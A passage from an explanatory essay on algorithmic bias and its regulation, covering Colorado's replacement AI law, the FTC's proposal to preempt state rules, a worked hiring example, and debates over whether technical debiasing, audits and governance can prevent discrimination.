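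The vendor supplies nearly all of this evidence. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts, which agencies need to change only where practicable. Agencies can decide whether to apply the principles to image generators, the source of the order's best-known example.

Truth-seeking is a workable standard for pictures of historical scenes, but how often pictures of "a judge" should show a woman remains a value choice.

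Some debiasing methods would fit the federal view of bias well. Karvonen and Marks edited language models so that they treated identical CVs almost the same regardless of the applicant's name, which is the equal treatment of individuals that Trump's orders demand.

### Colorado's law and its replacement

Colorado took the opposite approach in 2024. Its AI Act would have required companies to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", which covered unlawful differences in impact as well as in treatment. Companies would also have had to run a risk management programme and regularly assess their systems' effects.

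Businesses objected to the cost. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports fears in the technology industry that companies would avoid doing business in the state. The law's uncertainty was also a fair complaint, because a duty of reasonable care is harder to follow than a precise rule, and a company may not know what care was reasonable until a court decides. The law's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, later conceded that "it was pretty aggressive", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

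Colorado first postponed its AI law from February to June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law in April (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). On 27 April, a federal court temporarily barred the state from enforcing it (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The governor signed a replacement on 14 May.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers software that materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and public benefits. The developer must tell its customers what the system is for, what kinds of data it was trained on and where it is known to fail. An organisation that uses the system must notify people beforehand. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to explain the software's role in plain language. The person can then ask the organisation to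 correct wrong data and have a human reconsider the decision, as far as that is commercially reasonable.

The new law dropped the duty of reasonable care and the impact assessments (Morrison Foerster, 2026), which weakens its protection against bias more than any other change. A rejected applicant will learn that software helped to reject them, but not whether it rejects their group more often. The human reviewer must have the authority to overrule the software and must not simply defer to it, which is better than a nominal check. But a reviewer who looks at one case at a time can still miss a bias that appears only in averages, as doctors did with the hospital risk score.

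Hospitals and health insurers are also largely exempt, except as employers, so the law would have done little about that score. They only have to give patients a general notice that they use advanced technology, though decisions about financial assistance require more detail.

The law leaves older discrimination statutes in place and makes clear that they apply to decisions made with software. It divides fault between the developer and the organisation using the system according to what each did, and neither can use a contract to make the other pay for its own discrimination. This deals with the problem of divided responsibility raised in the Workday case.

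Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. Penalties run up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, but a company usually gets 60 days to fix a problem first. Legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming the work would take less than half of one employee's time. New York City's experience with its audit law suggests that enforcement on this scale will not find many violations.

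The attorney general is still writing the detailed rules, which the law requires by 1 January 2027. Crenshaw (2026) gives the view of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. He complains that companies will see the final rules only shortly before they have to follow them, and that the state has published no estimate of the cost. The Chamber wants companies to have at least a year to prepare. The attorney general has offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objects that this promise is not binding. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) reports that it and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules at the same stage.

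### The federal challenge to state rules

Colorado also faces federal pressure. Another order, Executive Order 14365, singled out the state's original law as one that could "force AI models to produce false results", according to Arnold & Porter (2026). It instructed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, to explain how federal law overrides state laws that make companies alter truthful outputs.

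The FTC published its proposal on 1 July 2026. Rozen and Godoy (2026) report in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* that companies could break federal law by training chatbots to avoid discriminatory responses. The FTC argues that customers expect accurate answers, so a company that secretly steers the answers towards another goal deceives them. It argues that federal law should prevail over state laws that punish discriminatory results, because those laws give companies a reason to do this. Steptoe points out that under the proposal companies could still obey both state and federal law by telling users prominently that the system puts compliance with state law ahead of accuracy.

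The FTC's argument assumes that the output was accurate before anyone corrected it. A picture of white Founding Fathers was accurate, but the hospital score was an inaccurate measure of illness, and changing the label it was trained to predict made it both fairer and better at finding sick patients. A ban on discriminatory results can push a developer towards changes that reduce accuracy or improve it, so the argument is much stronger for some systems than for others.

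The proposal also fits poorly with Colorado's current law. PPC Land reports that the FTC names the law as amended in 2026, but the amended version no longer contains the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. According to Tech Policy Press, even the original did not expressly require companies to build in ideological bias. The current law still requires notices, explanations and reviews, but none of these oblige a company to change its model's answers, although liability under older discrimination statutes might lead it to do so.

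The FTC's power to override state laws in this way is doubtful. EPIC (2026) argues that doing so requires an act of Congress. *US FTC proposal to preempt state AI laws raises First Amendment concerns* (Miller and Whitford, 2026) reports that even some supporters of overriding state laws worry about free speech or doubt that the proposal would work. If the proposal fails in court, companies that fear a federal investigation may still stop correcting their models. Civil-rights advocates have warned that federal policy could hinder state action against discriminatory AI (Brown, 2026, *Civil Rights Groups Warn AI Could Become the Next Front*).

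### One hiring model under each rule

Suppose an employer uses a model to choose candidates for an office job. The model selects everyone with a college degree and rejects everyone else. One hundred people apply from each of two ethnic groups, and 60 in group A and 40 in group B have degrees. Changing only an applicant's ethnicity would not change the model's decision.

The model does not discriminate by the equal-treatment standard in Trump's April 2025 order, and federal agencies would give the case a low priority. It does show adverse impact by the four-fifths test, because the impact ratio is 40 ÷ 60, or 0.67, and *z* is about 2.8. A rejected applicant could still sue under the 1991 statute, and the employer would have to show that the job needs a degree.

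In the EU, from December 2027, the developer of a new model like this would have to look for the gap before selling the model. The gap would not automatically make the model illegal. The developer would have to judge whether the gap was likely to lead to indirect discrimination, which depends on whether the degree requirement is an appropriate and necessary way to fill the job.

Colorado's new law would require the employer to tell the 40 rejected applicants in group A and the 60 in group B about the model's role, but it would not require anyone to calculate the two selection rates. An applicant who discovered the gap between them could still bring a claim under the state's older discrimination law. The 2024 law would have required the employer to look for the gap.

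The "woke AI" order would apply only if the model were a language model and a federal agency were buying it. The 60–40 split would not conflict with the order, but a hidden instruction to equalise the two groups could.

The rules also differ over how the employer may close the gap. The table shows two possible repairs, with invented results for the second:

| Selection method | Group A selected | Group B selected | Same answer for identical applications? | Impact ratio |
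|---|---|---|---|---|
| College degree | 60 | 40 | Yes | 0.67 |
| College degree, then adjusted to equal numbers | 50 | 50 | No | 1.0 |
| Test of the skills the job needs | 52 | 48 | Yes | 0.92 |

To get equal numbers in the second row, the employer rejects ten graduates from group A and accepts ten people without degrees from group B. This passes the four-fifths test, but Trump's order condemns it, and American employment law already forbids employers from using different cut-offs for different races.

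The skills test in the third row satisfies both standards, because everyone faces the same requirement and the gap is small. The April 2025 order even asks officials to advise employers on giving people access to jobs whether or not they went to college. A strict supporter of equal treatment might still object if the employer changed the requirement only because of the racial gap. If the skills test also produced a 60–40 split but predicted performance well, the employer would again have to choose between the two standards.

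## The argument that technical fixes are not enough, and the replies

An employer cannot determine from its data whether to choose equal treatment or equal results. Critics of debiasing often conclude from this that technical fixes are not enough. That conclusion can mean either that people must make value choices to decide what a fair system would do, or that technical debiasing achieves little.

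These claims need separate arguments. With the hospital risk score, people had to decide what the care programme was for, but a technical change then removed most of the measured bias in a test. So someone can accept that value choices are unavoidable and still think debiasing is very valuable.

Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019) divided the participants in this debate into "bias-fixers", who want to repair AI systems, and "bias-blockers", who think AI has no place in some high-stakes decisions. The fixers held the dominant view at the time and included most of the large technology companies. Someone could take both positions on different systems, for example by wanting to repair hospital scores and ban sentencing scores.

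### Why measurement cannot settle what is fair

The simplest argument that value choices are unavoidable is that fairness measures conflict when base rates differ between groups. Mathematics can show the trade-offs of satisfying each measure, but somebody has to decide which measure matters most.

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the choice with hiring and criminal justice. If hiring software wrongly passes a weak CV, the employer wastes an interview, but if it wrongly rejects a good one, the applicant loses the chance at the job. In criminal justice, a false positive can keep someone in jail, so a court may care most about spreading those errors equally.

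Defenders of algorithms can accept this argument and reply that it applies equally to people. A manager who picks candidates by instinct also trades one kind of error against another, but nobody can see the trade-off, perhaps not even the manager. Kleinberg, Ludwig and Mullainathan, writing with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, argue that algorithms force people to be specific and so make the trade-offs between competing values visible. This is a good reason to prefer an explicit rule, provided somebody outside the organisation can read it.

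Another argument comes from discrimination law. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights asked Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, whether fairness measures match the legal test for discrimination. The argument of Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, runs roughly as follows:

1. Indirect discrimination means an unjustified disadvantage for a protected group, so a gap alone is not enough.
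2. Whether a gap is justified depends on the system's aim, the alternatives and the harm to the people affected.
3. A fairness measure can therefore show that a gap exists, but not whether it is discrimination.

In Weerts's example, a tool selects 60% of men's CVs and 33% of women's. It selects 80% of both men and women with a lot of work experience, but 40% of men and 30% of women with little. Most of the overall gap reflects experience, because about half of the men have a lot of it, compared with fewer than one in ten of the women.

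The employer may be able to justify most of the gap if the job requires long experience, but the same figures would count against the employer if a newcomer could learn the job in a month. Someone has to know the job to judge which is true. Someone also has to decide whom to compare, since a company's applicants may differ from the qualified people who never applied.

Even how an analyst presents a gap can affect the decision. One data professional whom Weerts interviewed pointed out that the gap between selection rates of 25% and 30% can be described as 5 percentage points or as 20%.

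The measurements are still useful, because without them the employer might not know there was a gap to justify. Weerts notes that the legal test is a comparison between groups, and that a measure which accounts for relevant differences, such as experience, can come close to it. The Institute (College voor de Rechten van de Mens, 2026) describes the development of fairness methods as positive. The argument shows that measurement also needs legal and practical judgment, but not how much debiasing can achieve.

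### Five ways to leave out the social setting

Selbst and colleagues are also concerned about what researchers lose when they reduce a court or workplace to a model's inputs and outputs:

1. Fairness is a property of a whole process, such as deciding who stays in jail before trial.
2. A model is only one part of that process, and people decide how to use it.
3. A guarantee that the model is fair is therefore not a guarantee that the process is fair.

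They describe five "traps" that result from forgetting this.

The framing trap is leaving out the people who act on the model's output. A vendor might promise that its bail score keeps the racial gap below a certain size, but this holds only if judges follow the score. If they overrule it more harshly for Black defendants, the gap will grow even though the model has not changed.

The portability trap is reusing a solution in a setting it does not suit. Programmers learn to value code that works anywhere, but a definition of fairness that suits hiring may not suit bail, and even two courts may have different problems. The debiased X-ray models that became less fair at other hospitals had a related weakness, although in their case the patients and images had changed, not the meaning of fairness.

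The formalism trap is treating a formula as the full meaning of fairness. For example, firing someone because of their race is illegal, but firing the same person for theft is not. The outcome is the same, so a measure based only on outcomes cannot distinguish the two.

The ripple effect trap is ignoring how a tool changes the people who use it. Judges sentence people for several reasons, including deterrence and rehabilitation. A score that predicts reoffending may lead judges to focus on locking up dangerous people, because that is the only aim for which they have a number.

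In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 50% in borderline cases. Albright explains that judges fear for their reputations if someone they release commits a violent crime, and that a recommendation helps protect them from blame. If so, whoever decides which scores lead to a lenient recommendation has some power over the judges as well as the software.

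The solutionism trap is assuming that the best solution must involve technology. A team that starts with a model and keeps improving it may never ask whether anyone should have built it.

A defender of technical fixes can reply that researchers can test for several of these problems. The child protection trials measured what happened to children after staff saw a score, so the results reflected the staff's decisions as well as the model's scores. Albright measured how judges reacted. Some fixes also work in more than one setting. When Karvonen and Marks edited language models' internal activity, the models treated applicants almost equally across different companies and instructions.

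This reply works well against the framing, portability and ripple effect traps if organisations run the tests. It does not work against formalism or solutionism, because people cannot use a trial to decide what fairness means or to find an alternative that nobody included in it. Selbst and colleagues want designers to keep working, but to treat people and institutions as part of the system from the start.

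### When closing a gap repairs nothing

Weerts goes further than saying that measures need interpretation. She concludes that debiasing methods which simply keep a gap between groups below a limit do not effectively prevent discrimination. Her objection is about causes:

1. The same gap can come from scarce data about one group, from bad labels or from real inequality.
2. A method that only minimises the gap treats all these causes alike.
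3. It can therefore close the gap without helping the people whom the system treated unfairly.

Suppose prejudiced managers rejected some good candidates years ago, and a model learned from their decisions. Nobody knows which rejections were unfair. A program that equalises the model's error rates, measured against those records, may select the people who deserved a chance, but only by luck.

A developer can also close a gap between groups by making things worse for the better-treated group, which researchers call levelling down. Suppose a city's fraud model wrongly flags 300 of 1,000 honest people in group A and 200 of 1,000 in group B. If the developer makes the model flag another 100 honest people in group B, the false positive rates become equal, but nobody in group A is better off and the city investigates 100 more honest people.

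Weerts interviewed 14 data professionals in the Dutch public and semi-public sector. All of them checked whether groups were over- or under-represented among the people selected and, where they could, whether errors were unequal across groups. None reported using the standard debiasing methods, and several were reluctant to use them. The sample is small, and a method can work even if few people use it, but the interviews suggest that these methods have influenced Dutch practice less than the hundreds of papers about them would imply.

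Many of Weerts's own remedies are technical, which is the main weakness of her argument as a case against technical fixes in general. She recommends collecting more data about groups for whom a model works badly, choosing a better label, and checking randomly selected cases so that the records no longer depend on past suspicions. These changes count as debiasing in the broad sense. Her argument is against equalising numbers without first diagnosing the problem, and the repair of the hospital score supports it because that repair began with a diagnosis.

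A repair can also succeed when nobody knows the cause of the bias, as Karvonen and Marks's edit did. Their aim was unusually clear, since the model only had to treat the same CV the same way whatever the name. Weerts's report doesn't cover generative AI, so their result doesn't contradict her conclusion, but it does limit how far that conclusion extends.

There is also good evidence for some standard methods. In 2021 Kit Rodolfa, Hemank Lamba and Rayid Ghani published a study of models that help public programmes in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety decide whom to assist. They kept the number of places fixed and set a separate threshold for each group, so that the programme would identify the same share of people in need in every group. This made the results substantially fairer with a negligible loss of accuracy.

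The study undermines the common assumption that fairness requires a large loss of accuracy. But it relied on recorded outcomes, so it could not correct biased labels. Using separate thresholds for different groups also means treating people with the same score differently. American employers may not do this by race, but whether a welfare office may do it to offer extra help is a different legal question. Weerts says it is hard to draw the line between preventing discrimination and giving preference.

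### The case that algorithms are easier to fix

The economist Sendhil Mullainathan worked on both the hospital study and a well-known experiment on human prejudice. In the experiment, he and Marianne Bertrand answered real job advertisements with invented CVs, and applicants with white-sounding names got 50% more invitations to interview than those with distinctively Black names. He uses the contrast between the two projects, in Mullainathan (2019), in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, to make an argument with two premises:

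1. An auditor can ask an algorithm about hundreds of thousands of people under identical conditions, while people's accounts of their own decisions shift and often come afterwards.
2. A developer can change software and test the result, while attempts to change people, such as implicit bias training, have modest effects at best.
3. Discrimination is therefore easier to find and to fix in algorithms than in people.

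The CV experiment took months of faxing applications and waiting for calls. It showed discrimination on average but did not identify which employers were responsible. The hospital analysis did not require secrecy or invented patients.

The best-known evidence that algorithms could also make better decisions comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), which studied more than 750,000 bail decisions in New York City between 2008 and 2013. New York law required judges to consider whether a defendant would return to court, so the researchers trained a model to predict failure to appear. The inputs included the current charge, criminal record and age, but not race.

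Nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. The researchers dealt with this partly by comparing lenient and strict judges, whose defendants were similar because the courts assigned cases more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The algorithm picks the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, leaving 80. The researchers know how all 90 behaved, so they can compare the remaining 80 with the 80 the strict judge released.

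In a simulation of the whole system, the algorithm reduced failures to appear by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing failures to appear. One reason was that judges released nearly half of the defendants in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those they released missed court. The algorithm on its own slightly raised the share of Black defendants among people in jail. When the researchers required equal release rates for every race, failures to appear still fell by about 23%, nearly as much as without that requirement.

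These large gains come from a simulation in which the algorithm made every decision, but real judges can overrule it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. This supports the view that the algorithm was better than most judges, but also suggests that a court that leaves judges in charge would lose some of the simulated benefit.

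Better predictions can still be biased. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) also used New York bail data and a model without race as an input. The model recommended release for white defendants at a rate 8 percentage points higher than for Black defendants who were equally likely to break the conditions of release. Its recommendations were easy to obtain, but estimating this gap required new statistical methods, again because outcomes exist only for people whom judges released.

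The same problem affects fraud checks and loans, where organisations usually know the outcomes only for people they investigated or accepted. Choosing some people at random would fill the gap, but Weerts's interviewees said that inspectors resent visits that will almost certainly find nothing, and that lending to someone who probably can't repay may harm that person.

Hiring is harder still, because people disagree about what a good employee is. Manish Raghavan, a computer scientist who examined public material from 19 hiring software vendors, told Fortune (2019) that a vendor might raise a client's diversity figures without recommending the right people.

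Mullainathan's comparison is persuasive for problems like the hospital score, where researchers had the records and a better label was available, but much weaker for a commercial model whose owner keeps the data secret. He accepts this limit, and argues that algorithms can reduce discrimination only with "proper regulation", which he said the United States lacked. He also warns that better algorithms would not remove the deeper inequalities in American society.

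### Whether to build the system at all

In 2021 Agathe Balayn and Seda Gürses of Delft University of Technology wrote *Beyond Debiasing* for European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups. They objected that European policy had concentrated on bias in data and algorithms, and that this narrow focus left other questions unasked. Their argument can be put like this:

1. Debiasing usually starts after someone has decided to build a system.
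2. It lets the companies and engineers who control the system define the bias and decide when they have fixed it.
3. It can therefore hide the question of whether to build the system, and strengthen the people who control it, even if it makes the system fairer between groups.

For example, a city might buy a fraud model with an equally low error rate for every nationality. The city would still be collecting more data about poor residents. It might also become dependent on the vendor and find it hard to return to its old process after the experienced caseworkers had left. Comparing error rates would not reveal any of these problems.

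The usual reply is that rejecting a model leaves the existing process in place, and that process may be worse. Mullainathan told Communications of the ACM (*Keeping Algorithms Fair*) that when an algorithm turns out to be biased, people should worry even more about human decision-making.

Dropping an algorithm does not correct disparities that come from staff's own choices, as a case involving Dutch student grants shows. DUO, the agency that pays the grants, checked whether students who claimed the higher grant for living away from home really did so. Weerts cites an audit which found that staff manually selected students with a non-European migration background for home visits six times as often as students of Dutch or European origin.

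The reply is strong against anyone who assumes that a process without AI is fair, but it compares only two options. DUO or a city could also check people at random, train its staff or simplify its rules. One of Weerts's interviewees noted that some groups are flagged more often because they do not know about a payment they owe. In such cases, clearer information could prevent both the mistake and the investigation.

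Weerts is undecided about using algorithms to detect fraud. In *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, an article in her university's magazine, Cursor, she partly agrees with Amnesty International, which thinks the Dutch government has failed so clearly that it might be better to stop using them. As an engineer, she still thinks detecting fraud this way should be possible in some cases. But she doubts that it is efficient once a government has paid for the necessary experts and upkeep, and suggests that preventing fraud might be a better use of the money.

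So the case for building a system has to include its full cost and a comparison with the best alternative, which may not be the current staff.

### What governance would consist of

If value choices are unavoidable and debiasing works only under some conditions, governance is needed to make those choices and check those conditions. Its main parts are a legitimate way to set the goal and the measure, outside audits with access to data, appeals, monitoring after release, and the power to stop the system. The evidence for them is uneven and comes mostly from individual cases.

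Developers often set the goal by default. Several of Weerts's interviewees said they should not have to decide how much inequality a system's benefits can justify, but felt that organisations left too much of that decision to them. According to Cursor, the Institute recommends a team that includes at least a lawyer, a data scientist and an expert in the field concerned.

That minimum leaves out the people the system will assess. Consulting them may not be enough if their advice isn't binding. Amsterdam went ahead with Smart Check, its welfare-fraud model, against the advice of a council that included welfare recipients.

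The evidence for outside audits is better. Researchers with access to detailed records found biases that ordinary checks had missed in the hospital score and the pymetrics hiring models. New York City's weakly enforced audit law achieved much less.

Privacy does not have to prevent such audits. The auditors of the student grants used records from the Dutch national statistics office, which holds data on migration background. The government's economic research bureau has developed a tool that lets a third party test an agency's algorithm without giving the agency sensitive information about individuals. But even the statistics office has no data on religion or sexual orientation, so these methods cannot detect every kind of bias.

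Appeals can correct individual mistakes, but only if people know there is something to appeal. According to NL Times, a Dutch state commission on discrimination warned that citizens often do not know that the government is profiling them or which criteria it uses. Applicants who do appeal see only the decision in their own case, so they cannot see a pattern across cases.

A public body can help here by ruling on the whole system. In 2023 the company behind the dating app Breeze suspected that its matching algorithm was less accurate for people with dark skin, and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that it had to take measures against discrimination. The ruling established what Breeze had to do, but it doesn't show that users later got better matches. Institutions can also be required to find affected people without waiting for complaints, as when American transplant hospitals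 had to search their own lists for patients whom the old kidney formula had delayed.

Monitoring caught the reversal of bias in Amsterdam's pilot, but monitoring is only useful if somebody acts on the result and sticks to the decision. British police chiefs ordered a correction to biased face-search software, then undid it a month later.

The power to stop a system works best when the people who hold it do not depend on the system's results. Amsterdam's alderman and Google both stopped their systems fairly quickly. But Google acted under intense public pressure, which a less visible system, such as a hospital score, might never attract.

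Governance can fail even when all the institutions exist. Three separate reviewers approved Smart Check before its pilot went wrong. The state commission said Dutch oversight bodies had repeatedly warned about unlawful or discriminatory uses of personal data. It also said monitoring was becoming harder as more agencies adopted algorithms.

More paperwork may not help. Weerts's interviewees described privacy assessments that took years, and said staff treated long questionnaires as checklists. Many interviewees still thought the essential part was discussing whether an algorithm was justified.

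According to the interviewees, some organisations decide not to test for discrimination at all because they fear for their reputations. A law that punished organisations only for bias they had documented would give an advantage to those that don't test. Requiring every organisation to test would remove that advantage, but only if a regulator checked that they had done it.
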